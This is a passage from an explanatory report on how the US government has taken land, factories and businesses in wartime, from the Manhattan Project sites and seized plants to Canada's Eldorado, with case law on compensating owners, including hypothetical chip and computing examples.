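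The verdicts partly support the owners' case. Schroeder reports that courts often doubled the compensation and sometimes raised it much more. But the juries came from a community that distrusted the project, and they were valuing farms in a boom year, so their awards could be too high even if the Army's offers were too low.

### Native peoples at Hanford

The Wanapum lived on the Hanford land year round, and the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce fished, hunted and gathered in the Columbia Basin in winter. The museum reports that none of the four received compensation. The Army classified its 3,218 tracts as private, state, county, irrigation district, railroad or federal property, and had no category for people who used the land without a deed. The government had pressed tribes to cede much of the region in the mid-19th century.

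The Army barred all four peoples from returning, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The Army made a limited exception for the Wanapum, who had to resettle at Priest Rapids. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge at Hanford, promised their chief, Johnny Buck, that trucks would take his people to an island near White Bluffs each morning to fish. Buck wrote to Matthias that winter that the Army had repeatedly failed to keep the arrangement, and after a meeting in April 1944 Matthias agreed to issue passes.

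This kind of permission was weaker than any interest in the table above. It gave the Wanapum no rent, no fixed term and no enforceable right, and the military withdrew it after two years, according to Schroeder.

### Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico site for designing the bomb, needed far less private land because the Forest Service already controlled most of the site. In March 1943 Stimson asked the agriculture secretary for about 45,000 acres for a "demolition range", and the secretary agreed in April on condition that the Army protect the forest from fire. The Army paid ranchers between $20 and $30 for each animal that had grazed there under permit.

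The most useful private property was the Los Alamos Ranch School, a boys' boarding school whose buildings could house the first scientists. On December 7, 1942, its director, A. J. Connell, received a letter from Stimson saying that the Army was taking the property. The school's lawyers negotiated a price of $350,000 for 54 buildings and 470 acres. The owners of the nearby Anchor Ranch negotiated a price of $25,000 for 320 acres, four houses and a small barn.

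The rest belonged mainly to Hispano families, whose farms on the plateau dated from homestead claims made since the 1880s. Many lived there in summer and in the Rio Grande valley in winter. The Army bought some of these farms and condemned others under the Second War Powers Act. The Army reported that a few owners objected to the price and most settled without trouble.

The families remembered armed soldiers, little or no warning, and letters in English that they could not read. Marcos Gomez testified in 1998 that men with rifles had told his family to leave by the next day. Maria Ernestina Montoya gave a similar account in High Country News' *Homesteaders sue over ancestral land*, and the magazine reported that soldiers had used the family's livestock for target practice. These accounts were given decades later, some by people seeking compensation, but they agree on the main points.

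The records of the condemnation cases are firmer evidence. Matthews and Ebright (2007), in the New Mexico newspaper *La Jicarita*, describe files in which owners were listed as "address unknown" and notified only through a local newspaper. Officials valued Enrique Montoya's 62.5 acres at $425, and the court awarded him $1,250, though he never appeared in the case. Donaciano Gomez's family lost 160 acres, several log buildings and its livestock. The award was $1,300, and the government mailed the check to a false address.

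The Army spent $424,971 on the whole Los Alamos site. About $50,000 of that went to everyone other than the school and the ranch, including the holders of grazing permits. The National Park Service's *Hispanic Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory* lists prices of $225 an acre for the school, $43 for the ranch and $7 to $23 for the homesteads. The $225 figure probably leaves out most of the school's buildings, because the full payment for the school works out to about $745 an acre.

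Matthews and Ebright put the true value of the homesteads at $642,272, which would make mountain farmland with little water worth more per acre than the school's land. The ranch is a more conservative comparison. At the ranch's rate of $43 an acre, Montoya would have received about $2,700 and Gomez about $6,900, before counting any buildings. The ranch may have had better land, but in Gomez's case the difference in quality would have to explain a gap of more than five to one.

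Some homesteading families at Los Alamos believed they would get their land back after the war, but the government had taken full title, so it had no legal duty to return the land. San Ildefonso Pueblo, a neighboring Native community, had only lent its land, on the understanding that it would be returned. In 1997 Congress told the Energy Department to transfer about 4,400 acres of surplus land at Los Alamos to the pueblo and the county. The homesteaders' descendants asked for 2,500 acres, and the energy secretary offered nine acres for a monument.

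In 1999 the Army Corps of Engineers searched the titles and concluded that the wartime takings had met the legal requirements. The descendants sued in 2000, but the courts dismissed their claims as filed too late and never tested the Corps's conclusion. Schiller and Matthews (2007) report that the families then turned to Congress, which created a $10 million fund in October 2004. The government admitted no illegal conduct, but it acknowledged that the Hispano owners had received less than others and that many had had no lawyer.

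The fund covered 32 tracts totaling about 2,488 acres. Lawyers took 20 percent, and the rest went to heirs based on the size of the tract, the number of claims on it and how closely they were related to the original owner. A few elderly claimants received about $100,000. Where five generations shared a claim, some payments were as low as $150.

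## Taking over a working plant or company

A working business can fail in days if its managers walk out or its suppliers stop delivering, whereas farmland changes little while the government and the owner argue over its price. A government that takes over a business has to find people to run it, keep the workers coming in, collect from customers and meet the next payroll. It also needs to know how to make the product, and much of that knowledge is in the heads of engineers and foremen.

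The Army met most of these problems in 1941 at Air Associates, a small company in Bendix, New Jersey, that sold airplane parts and had begun to make some. It had about $1.4 million in Army contracts. Its managers kept challenging the union's right to represent the workers, and strikes were delaying deliveries. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered a seizure on October 30. According to the Army's official history of wartime labor, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, production soon returned to normal, but the company was so short of money that it might not have been able to pay the wages the union wanted. The government made advance payments on its contracts, and the company's main bankers eased their terms. At the War Department's urging, the directors reluctantly replaced the managers.

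The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later. Within three months the company had fallen behind again, and production improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The old managers had prolonged the labor dispute, but they apparently knew how to run the plant.

### How a wartime seizure worked

Most American seizures in the Second World War began with the National War Labor Board, set up in January 1942 with four members each for the public, employers and workers. Employers and unions had promised to avoid strikes and lockouts during the war and to accept the board's decisions. If a company or union rejected a decision, the board could refer the case to the president.

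The president then signed an executive order directing a cabinet secretary, usually the secretary of war, to take possession. In the Air Associates order, Roosevelt (1941) let the secretary use troops if necessary and exercise the company's existing contract rights, so the Army did not have to negotiate a new agreement with every supplier and customer. A seizure could happen quickly. The War Department recommended this one on October 30, Roosevelt signed the order within hours, and Colonel Roy Jones took possession the next morning.

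The Army preferred to have the company's own managers run the plant as its agents, and in most seizures they agreed. *Executive Order 9593* (Truman Library), a typical order from 1945, required the secretary to leave managers their functions "to the maximum degree possible". The Army then had to find out which wages and rules applied on the day it arrived. The War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 (the Smith-Connally Act) generally required the agency in charge to keep them unless the board changed them.

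Managers tried to use the Army's presence to punish strike leaders or weaken the union, and unions tried to use it to get rid of hostile supervisors and settle old grievances. In some plants the Army therefore required its approval for any serious punishment until tensions had eased.

A seized plant could run on either the company's money or the government's. Government money created legal problems because it put the workers on a federal payroll. Officials doubted, for example, that they could require federal employees to remain union members, or that they could pay a wage increase for work done before the seizure.

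Under the 1943 law, the government had to return a plant within 60 days after production recovered. Before leaving, the Army tried to settle pending grievances, hand over union dues and get the company and the union to sign a contract. Under its checklist, officers should leave at the end of a shift if the government had been paying the plant's bills, and during a shift if the company had.

These steps worked poorly when the owners would not cooperate. The S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston, which made shells and woodworking machinery, rejected a board order on union membership and arbitration in August 1942. Roosevelt ordered a seizure even though the plant was in full production and nobody was on strike. The company's president and vice president held a controlling interest, so the Army could not get the directors to replace them. Instead, it brought in the Murray Company of Texas, a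 maker of cotton-processing machinery, to run the business.

Murray stayed for the rest of the war. The Army's Ordnance Department found cheaper shells elsewhere and repeatedly asked to end the Woods contract. By then the lumber industry was short of the woodworking machines, and Murray was reluctant to make them without the more profitable shell work. War Department officials also feared that closing the machinery plant would harm the government's labor policy, so the Army kept buying the shells. It returned the company at the end of August 1945, three years after the seizure.

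### Private radio stations, 1917–1920

The Navy's control of radio in the First World War came closer to a government takeover of a technology. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the country's radio stations on April 6, 1917, the day Congress declared war on Germany. The U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) cites the radio act of 1912, the forerunner of today's emergency communications power, as the authority. A later version of the order, printed as *Executive Order Assuming Control of Radio Communication* (1918), also cites the Constitution and the declaration of war.

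The Navy already had 55 stations and took over 59 commercial ones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. It closed the stations it did not need and connected the rest into one system. Navy stations broadcast messages to all ships at set times, so ships could receive orders without revealing their positions by replying. High-power stations kept up contact with Britain, France and Italy. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reports that the Navy also earned thousands of dollars from private messages, despite tight wartime restrictions on them.

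Navy-Radio's *Engineering Bureau WWI*, the Navy's own account of its engineering work, credits the Navy with more efficient transoceanic service and with developing the radio compass, a navigational aid. The Navy wanted to keep the stations, so it had good reason to present its record favorably. The seizure joined military and commercial engineering under one buyer, but nobody knows how far private companies would have advanced in the same years with the same wartime demand.

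In December 1916, before the United States entered the war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy all commercial radio stations within two years and license no new ones. The leading opponent was the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, a British company's subsidiary that dominated American commercial radio. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that during the war the company claimed Americans held a substantial share of its stock, but could provide no proof when a federal agency asked it to show that they held more than half.

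Congress had not acted on Daniels's proposal when the war began. The Navy, which already controlled the stations, bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal ones, leaving Marconi its four high-power stations. The purchases increased the number of Navy-owned stations from 58 to 111. When Daniels asked Congress in December 1918 to make the Navy's control permanent, Representative George Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of buying the stations after a House committee had refused to approve the purchase. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919.

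Most Navy officials then gave up on a government monopoly and backed a strong private company under American control. General Electric formed that company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), in October 1919, and RCA absorbed American Marconi. The government returned the remaining stations to their owners on March 1, 1920, almost three years after taking them. By then the government owned most coastal stations, and some places had no adequate private service. Congress therefore let the Navy carry commercial messages in those places for two years, extended this permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

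The owners got their stations back on schedule, but the industry did not return to its prewar structure. The temporary power had given the Navy the time and leverage to buy property that Congress had not agreed to acquire.

### North American Aviation, June 1941

Workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike on June 5, 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. On June 9, Roosevelt signed *Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941) to seize the plant. The order directed the secretary of war to protect returning workers and hire a civilian adviser on labor relations.

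The strike collapsed almost at once. *Army Takes Over Plant*, a June 10 news report in Papers Past, quotes the Army commander in the area as reporting "Employees streaming in". It also quotes Attorney General Robert Jackson's view that the situation looked more like an insurrection than a strike.

The legal basis for the Inglewood order was weak. A list of presidential seizures attached to Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case shows that the order cited no statute. Roosevelt relied on the company's government contracts and on the government's ownership of machinery, materials and unfinished work in the plant. The 1940 draft law allowed seizures, but it was aimed at owners who refused government orders, and at Inglewood the workers had stopped production.

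The Army held the plant for 23 days and returned it on July 2, after the company and the union agreed to a wage increase and a rule on union membership. The stoppage had lasted only five days. This is a strong example of a seizure restoring output, but the factory already had its designs, tools and trained workers, so the government only had to get the workers back on the job.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

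Montgomery Ward was the country's second-largest mail-order business, with more than 600 stores, about 70,000 employees and annual sales of nearly $600 million. It made less than 2 percent of the products it sold. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, opposed unions and Roosevelt's policies. At the end of 1943 the company refused to renew a contract with its Chicago union, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers. It then rejected a board order to extend the contract while officials checked this claim.

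The union at Montgomery Ward went on strike on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to take the company's Chicago properties. Two days later Avery, who ran the company, refused to leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out in front of a photographer. The seizure accomplished little because Avery could still manage most of the company's business by telephone, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). About 60 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll called the seizure a mistake. The government left on May 9, as the workers voted to keep the union.

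The company still refused to accept the board's terms, and workers in Detroit struck in December. This time Roosevelt assigned the seizure to the War Department, over the department's objections, and the Army began taking properties in several cities on December 28. The managers refused to help. The Army impounded the company's records, dismissed store managers and took over other sites that were not part of the dispute but that the stores needed to operate.

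Attorney General Francis Biddle argued that the president's constitutional authority in wartime and the War Labor Disputes Act each supported the seizures. The Act covered any plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war effort. Montgomery Ward replied that it distributed goods and did not produce them, and that selling general merchandise was too far removed from the war.

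A federal trial judge agreed with Montgomery Ward on both points but left the Army in possession during the appeal. The Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling by two votes to one in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The majority took its definition of "production" from a 1938 wage and hour law, where the word included handling and transporting goods. The judges also noted that the company had filed 35,466 requests for priority supplies, telling the government that the war effort needed its goods.

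The majority fairly noted that the company was being inconsistent, since it had claimed a link to the war when it wanted scarce goods. But the judges read "production" very broadly, saying that children collecting waste paper and people selling war bonds were engaged in it. On that reading almost any business would qualify, and Congress would have had little reason to list manufacturing, production and mining.

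The government's practical evidence was also mostly about labor policy. The chairman of the War Labor Board warned that if a company this large successfully defied the board, the whole system for settling wartime disputes could break down. This was a serious reason to act, but it would have applied equally to a large company that sold nothing the armed forces could use.

The Supreme Court never settled the question. The government returned the stores on October 18, 1945, almost ten months after the second seizure, and in November the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment because the dispute was over. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute. The appeals court's opinion binds no court, but it shows how far judges may stretch a word in wartime.

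### How many seizures, and why

John Blackman's book on the practice lists 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes across American history. Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen during the Second World War, and Frankfurter lists about 50 between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945. These counts include the seizure of a whole industry, such as coal mining, as one case, so the number of individual workplaces seized was far higher. They also exclude seizures over other matters, such as prices.

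Seizures were rare compared with the number of disputes. From January 1942 to October 1944 the War Labor Board and its branches handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases, and the board sent 31 to the president. The threat of seizure may have persuaded other companies and unions to comply, though the figures cannot show how many.

At first the government seized businesses to restart weapons production, but by late 1943 it did so mainly to uphold the board's authority. That November the Army took over strike-bound tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for pocketbooks. According to an internal War Department memo, the government did not care about the tanneries' production "as such". In about ten of the wartime cases on Frankfurter's list, no strike was under way when the government took over.

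Seizures in the First World War were more often about production. Of the eight factories and other industrial buildings on the list for 1917 and 1918, four were taken to provide space for cartridge makers, two belonged to companies that had failed to fill compulsory orders, and one belonged to a gun maker that could not fulfill its contract. Only one seizure arose from a labor dispute.

| Business | Government control | Authority cited | Reason |
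|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow-Hartford Carpet, Massachusetts | December 1917–December 1919 | "Constitution and laws" | Space for a cartridge maker |
| Liberty Ordnance, Connecticut | January 1918–May 1919 | "Constitution and laws" | Failure to deliver 75 mm guns; American Can took over the plant |
| Smith & Wesson, Massachusetts | September 1918–January 1919 | "Constitution and laws" | Labor dispute; a government corporation ran the plant |
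| Federal Shipbuilding, New Jersey | August 1941–January 1942 | Government contracts and ownership of the ships | Strike |
| Western Electric, Baltimore | December 1943–March 1944 | War Labor Disputes Act | Strike against a ruling that barred segregation |
| Hughes Tool, Houston | September 1944–August 1945 | 1940 draft law | Union membership dispute, with no strike |
| About half of US oil refining capacity | From October 1945, with some plants held until February 1946 | 1940 draft law, as amended in 1943 | Strike over wages |

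A few Second World War takeovers had nothing to do with labor. In October 1944 the Navy took over the Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, in a dispute over the prices the company charged for war materials. *Executive Order 9493* (Roosevelt, 1944) relied on a tax law that let the military set prices for its suppliers.

The Army's history calls seizure an "unqualified success" at keeping production going. That is fair for most plants the Army ran, but the government's wider record was less consistent. Miners struck twice in June 1943 while the government held the coal mines. Workers also had a reason to return apart from Army management, because a seizure often brought them the wage increase or union terms their employer had refused.

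These cases are weak precedents for a government that wants a company's technology. U.S. officials did not use the seizures to obtain designs, even from advanced manufacturers. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky described Ken-Rad as a Kentucky company with about 5,000 employees that made radio tubes and did only essential war work. The Army took it over in April 1944 because of a dispute over wages and union membership. The same people kept making the tubes, so Army officers did not need to learn how.

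Taking possession of a factory also does not transfer the owner's patents, but federal law already lets the government and its contractors use a patented invention and leaves the owner to sue for payment. Unpublished know-how is harder to get. An officer can impound drawings and records, as the Army did with Montgomery Ward's files, but cannot make an engineer explain them well. The Woods case shows that a replacement company can run an ordinary machine shop, but it is weak evidence that one could take over a process that only the original staff understood.

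### Eldorado, 1942–1988

Canada secretly bought shares in Eldorado Gold Mines, which mined uranium ore near Great Bear Lake in the far north and refined it at Port Hope, Ontario. The government then took over the whole company. A state that gains control through shares does not have to replace the business's contracts, staff or records, because they remain with the same company.

Eldorado had produced radium for medicine, with uranium as a waste product. It was close to bankruptcy when the atomic bomb program began to need uranium. In March 1942 it received an American order for 60 tons of uranium oxide, enough to reopen the mine, according to a history quoted by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. From May it shipped 15 tons a month, at first partly from oxide already in the refinery yard.

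On July 15 the Canadian cabinet approved a secret order setting aside $4.9 million to buy a controlling stake in Eldorado, according to Toronto Metropolitan University. Eldorado then signed exclusive contracts to supply the Americans with 350 tons and later another 500. The cabinet could act by order under the War Measures Act, without a vote in Parliament, so it did not have to explain the purchase in public.

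In January 1944 the government, which already held a controlling share of the company, expropriated the rest. Canadians knew about the expropriation but not its main purpose, which was to secure uranium for the American, British and Canadian bomb program. Time's *Canada* reported after the war that the way the company had been run was another reason. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* cites incompetent management by its founders, the LaBine brothers. C. D. Howe, the minister in charge of war production, replaced them with his own choice of president, W. J. Bennett.

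American orders had reopened the mine and started uranium shipments before Canada bought any shares, though the takeover is often credited with securing the supply. A 1945 newspaper account quoted by Science for Peace, for example, says that the government's action in 1944 ensured the necessary uranium. A stronger argument for ownership is that it let the government decide who received the uranium, keep the sales secret and remove managers it did not trust. A purchase contract alone would not have given it all of these powers.

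Canada also kept the business far longer than the United States kept any of its seized factories. During the 1950s, every private uranium producer in Canada had to sell through Eldorado. The government began to privatize Eldorado in October 1988, 44 years after the expropriation, by merging it with a company owned by the province of Saskatchewan to form Cameco.

### Government-owned, contractor-operated plants

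The American atomic program got most of its factories without seizing any company. The government bought the land, paid for the buildings and machines, and hired experienced companies to run them. Under this model the contractor supplies managers and know-how and employs the workers. The government pays the contractor's costs, usually plus a fee, and owns the plant and its output, so it can change contractors without taking anyone's property.

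Government-owned, company-operated plants were common in the wider war effort. Thorpe's *Government-owned, company-operated war production facilities, 1944, 1950* lists bomber factories run by Douglas in Chicago and by North American in Kansas City among such plants for 1944. North American was operating a plant for the government three years after the Army had seized its factory in Inglewood.

In the atomic program, DuPont ran Hanford, while Tennessee Eastman and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran two of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The University of California managed Los Alamos. DuPont had no experience with nuclear reactors and was reluctant to take the job. It agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government received the patent rights. General Electric replaced DuPont as operator in September 1946, while the government continued to own the plant.

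This arrangement avoids the worst problem in the Woods and Montgomery Ward cases, where managers refused to help. A contractor has agreed to do the work and can put its best people on it. It also keeps control of its other factories and its secrets, which makes agreement easier. The contract can settle in advance who owns any new inventions, which the wartime seizure orders generally did not cover.

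But the company has to consent, and the government usually has to build the plant first. Hanford produced its first plutonium about two years after the Army chose the site. This arrangement does not work for a government that needs an existing factory next week, or a process that one company has and will not share. If the government seizes the factory, it still has to persuade the people who work there to help.

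## What owners are paid and when they get the property back

When a government takes a warehouse or factory and later returns it, there is no sale price on which to base the owner's compensation. American courts have had to work out what the use of a business is worth, mostly in cases about property the government took during the Second World War.

### Market value and what it leaves out

An owner who loses full title receives what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the date of the taking. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court listed losses this sum leaves out, though a real seller would count them: future profits, the cost of moving, and the goodwill attached to a location. The Court conceded that the consequences "often are harsh" but said any remedy would have to come from Congress. In 1970, Congress provided a partial remedy through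 relocation payments.

The government pays only for value that could pass from one owner to another. Suppose a farm would sell for $50,000, but the family would not part with it for less than $80,000, and the Army would pay $500,000 because no other site will do. The family receives $50,000, because neither its attachment to the land nor the Army's need raises the price. The juries at Oak Ridge and Hanford that awarded more than the government's figures were supposed to apply this measure.

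In *Pung v. Isabella County* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court called market value the default measure of compensation in eminent domain, while noting that the Court has refused to make it the only one. The justices accepted a $76,008 auction price for a Michigan home that the county had sold over unpaid taxes, although its tax assessment was $194,400. They reasoned in part that owners can usually avoid a tax sale by borrowing or by selling first. People whose land the government condemns rarely have that choice, so the decision gives officials little support for paying less than market value for a weapons site.

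The owner of taken property also receives interest if payment comes late, but a claim based on a contract or a statute may not carry interest. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the interest from an award of "just compensation" to a company that had built a hotel on Army land at West Point, because the company's claim came from a 1920 law and a lease.

### Borrowing a leased building

In 1928 General Motors took a 20-year lease on a Chicago warehouse and fitted it out to store car parts. On June 8, 1942, the government sued for the use of about 93,000 square feet until June 30, 1943, and the judge granted possession that day. The company moved its stock and tore out bins and fixtures, and the space was ready by June 19.

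A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly what the floor would have rented for empty. General Motors offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, but the trial judge kept those costs from the jury. The company also still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year. Together these costs came to about $117,000, three times the award.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in January 1945. The justices reasoned that if bare rent were enough, the government could take any building a year at a time, with options to renew, and never pay for the disruption. They held that compensation should be the price a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted to move in for a short time. A jury could consider reasonable moving costs in estimating that price, and the government had to pay separately for ruined fixtures.

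By General Motors's figures, a tenant who insisted on recovering its rent and moving costs would ask about $86,000, and the fixtures would add $31,000. The jury did not have to accept that price, because moving costs were evidence of what the market would pay, not expenses the government had to reimburse. Compensation still excluded lost sales and goodwill.

### Owner, tenant and lender

A tenant can claim moving costs only if the lease outlasts the government's occupation. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), which concerned a Salt Lake City building that the government took in November 1942. The government could stay until June 1945, or leave one or two years early with sixty days' notice. Tenants whose leases would have run out before June 1945 got no moving costs, since they would have had to move anyway. In a later warehouse case, the two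 sides agreed that counting removal costs raised the rental value by $25,600, but lower-court judges disagreed about which precedent applied.

A tenant who loses the rest of a lease receives the market value of the remaining term minus the rent it had agreed to pay. If the lease says it ends on condemnation, the tenant receives nothing. A lender's claim moves from the building to the compensation, and in a permanent taking the loan is normally repaid before the owner receives anything.

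Suppose the government takes full title to a building worth $1 million that carries a $600,000 mortgage. A tenant has five years left on a lease at $40,000 a year, for space that would now rent for $50,000. The lease is worth $10,000 a year to the tenant, or $50,000 in total before any discount for receiving the money early.

| Claimant | Lease says nothing about condemnation | Lease ends on condemnation |
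|---|---|---|
| Lender | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Tenant | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Owner | $350,000 | $400,000 |

In a temporary taking the mortgage stays in force, so the owner has to keep up the payments while waiting for the government's rent.

### Taking a whole business for a time

The Army took the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes. Three brothers ran the family company that owned the laundry. Most of the 180 employees stayed, and one of the brothers stayed as operating manager. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its own customers for more than three years.

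A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year, or $252,000 in all, and added $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The company instead wanted compensation equal to the drop in the plant's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this measure in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) because an owner whose property held its value would then receive nothing for years of use.

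The choice of rent also reduced the interest, because each year's rent fell due at the start of that year and the 6 percent interest on it ran only from then. By the verdict in March 1946, the interest came to about $30,000. It would have been about $50,000 if all the rent had been due on the first day.

The harder issue was the value of the laundry's customer lists, which it had built up over many years and said were worthless by the time the Army left. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider them. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay whatever these "trade routes" would have been worth to a buyer for the period of the occupation. An owner who loses a building for good can take the customers to a new one, but the Kimballs could not sensibly buy a second laundry when the Army might return the first at the end of any year.

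Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, objected that the Army had never used the customer lists and had no use for them. He also pointed out that the government would have owed nothing for them if it had taken the plant permanently. The majority answered that compensation depends on the owner's loss, whatever the government gains. The difference Douglas pointed out is less odd under that test, though it means that taking a business temporarily can cost the government something that buying its premises would not.

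The laundry still had to prove that its customers had a value apart from the plant. It had earned an average of $39,375 a year. One government witness valued the physical property at $433,500, and a 6 percent return on that would be about $26,000. The remaining $13,400 a year might be due to the customers, which would come to about $48,000 over the 3.6 years of the taking. But the company had claimed that the property was worth about $650,000, and a 6 percent return on that would account for nearly all its earnings, leaving almost nothing for the customers. An owner who argues for a high plant value to get a higher rent therefore weakens the claim for the business. The Court did not endorse 6 percent or any other rate, and it sent the case back for a judge to weigh the evidence.

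A government that condemns a business to continue operating it, as cities have done with waterworks, must also pay for its value as a going concern.

### Losses during a seizure

Pewee Coal, a small Tennessee mining company, lost money every year from 1941 to 1949. The government held its mine from May 1 to October 12, 1943, to avert a national strike, and the company lost $36,128.96 in that period. The government required mine officials to act as its agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!". In the 1951 Supreme Court ruling (text on FindLaw), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking but split three ways on what the government owed.

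- Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that whoever runs a business bears its losses, so the government was liable for all of them.
- Justice Stanley Reed would have made the government pay only for losses that its own actions had caused. These came to $2,241.26, mostly for higher wages that the War Labor Board had ordered.
- Four dissenters would have paid nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure cost it any money or that anyone would have rented the mine.

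The company received $2,241.26, about 6 percent of its loss. It had not appealed for the rest, so Black's group could not have awarded more.

The government seized the mine three more times, the last time from May 1946 to June 1947, and the company sued again. In 1958 the U.S. Court of Claims, in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, treated Reed's narrower reasoning as the law. The judges traced only $4,145.48 of the company's $71,740.30 in losses to government orders. They also denied the company rent because they doubted that anyone would have rented the mine for a few months. The miners were on strike, the mine needed expensive repairs, and the company could not sublet it without the consent of two landlords.

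Suppose a factory is losing $100,000 a month when the Army takes it over, and an ordered pay raise increases the loss to $130,000. The owner would recover $30,000 a month under the 1958 reading and the full $130,000 under Black's. The narrower rule spares the government from supporting every failing company it has to take over, but it leaves owners who cannot prove their property has rental value with very little.

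### Prices that the government drove up

A government that is short of ships or semiconductors often raises their price by buying them, then seeks to seize some at the earlier price. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of the increase the government must pay. In March 1942, Cors bought a worn-out tug, built in 1895, from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent another $5,699.78 on it and did part of the work himself. That October, the War Shipping Administration requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. Cors took 75 percent of the offer, as the law allowed, and sued for more.

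The Court of Claims put the vessel's market value at $15,500, of which $5,000 came from wartime harbor traffic and the government's need for vessels. The law on requisitioned ships barred payment for any increase due to "the causes necessitating the taking", and the government offered $10,500. The Supreme Court agreed that the government did not have to pay a "hold-up value" that its own demand had created. But it limited the deduction to increases caused by the government's demand for that kind of vessel, earlier takings of similar vessels, or the expectation of a taking. Owners are still paid for value added by a general rise in prices or by their own repairs.

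If a computer chip sold for $30,000 before an emergency, and general inflation raised its price to $33,000 before government buying pushed it to $45,000, the owner of a requisitioned chip would receive $33,000, because compensation excludes the increase caused by government buying. The *Cors* opinion treated the ship law and the Constitution as setting the same standard on the facts of that case, so this exclusion could also reduce what the government pays for a computing facility.

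It is difficult to prove how much the government's own demand raised a property's value. The Supreme Court found that the evidence did not separate this demand from other causes and sent the case back. When the U.S. Court of Claims decided *Cors v. United States* again in 1951, the majority deducted nothing. Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in part, noted that the government had requisitioned 16 tugs between Cors's purchase and the taking. He would have deducted $1,500 and valued the tug at $14,000, though he admitted that no one could measure the effect exactly.

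### Property destroyed to keep it from an enemy

In December 1941 several oil companies, including Caltex, had storage terminals in Manila as Japanese forces approached. On December 25 the Army told them it was requisitioning the terminals. Caltex insisted on a receipt, and an officer wrote one in pencil. Army engineers blew up the terminals on the afternoon of December 31, as Japanese troops entered the city.

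After the war the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex Philippines* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require payment for them. The Army had destroyed the terminals to keep the enemy from using them, not to use them itself, and the Court compared this to burning a bridge in a retreat. The result was the same even though the action had been called a requisition.

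If the Army used $300,000 of a company's fuel and then destroyed its $2 million terminal, the company could claim $300,000 for the fuel and nothing for the terminal. Douglas and Black dissented, arguing that the public should bear the loss whenever the government uses one person's property for the war effort. On the majority's reasoning, an army that moved a chip plant's machines to another factory would owe their value, but it would probably owe nothing if it destroyed them days before an invader arrived. It is less clear whether the army would owe anything for a plant destroyed months before a feared invasion, because the majority relied on the enemy being about to arrive.

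### Customers displaced by a priority order

A company that fills a priority order cannot claim compensation for more profitable sales it had to postpone, but the Defense Production Act protects it from damages if other customers sue over the delay. Two First World War cases show when the government must compensate those customers.

In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer had a contract for steel plate at a price below the market. The government requisitioned the mill's output, and the buyer got no steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A year later the Court ruled for a customer whose ship was under construction. The government had taken the customer's place in the contract, which got it the ship early and at an old, much lower price. It had to pay the customer what the contract was worth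 at the time of the taking.

Suppose a cloud company has agreed to buy $10 million of chips, and a priority order sends them to the Pentagon instead. The company buys the same chips elsewhere for $14 million and probably cannot recover the extra $4 million from anyone. If the government had instead taken over the company's contract and bought the chips for $10 million itself, the company could claim roughly that $4 million.

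Owners have also lost in court when an order restricted production without taking their property. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered inessential, to free workers and equipment. According to the case summary on FindLaw, the government never took possession of the mines, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners. In an earlier coal case, the Court refused to make the government cover producers' losses on sales to private buyers at prices officials had fixed.

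### Ending control and repairing the damage

Wartime seizure orders seldom gave an end date. Roosevelt's 1941 order for the North American aircraft plant provided that he would end possession once he determined that private operation would meet defense needs. Truman's steel order left the decision to his commerce secretary. The 1943 labor law set a firmer limit of 60 days, but the 60 days began only once production had recovered.

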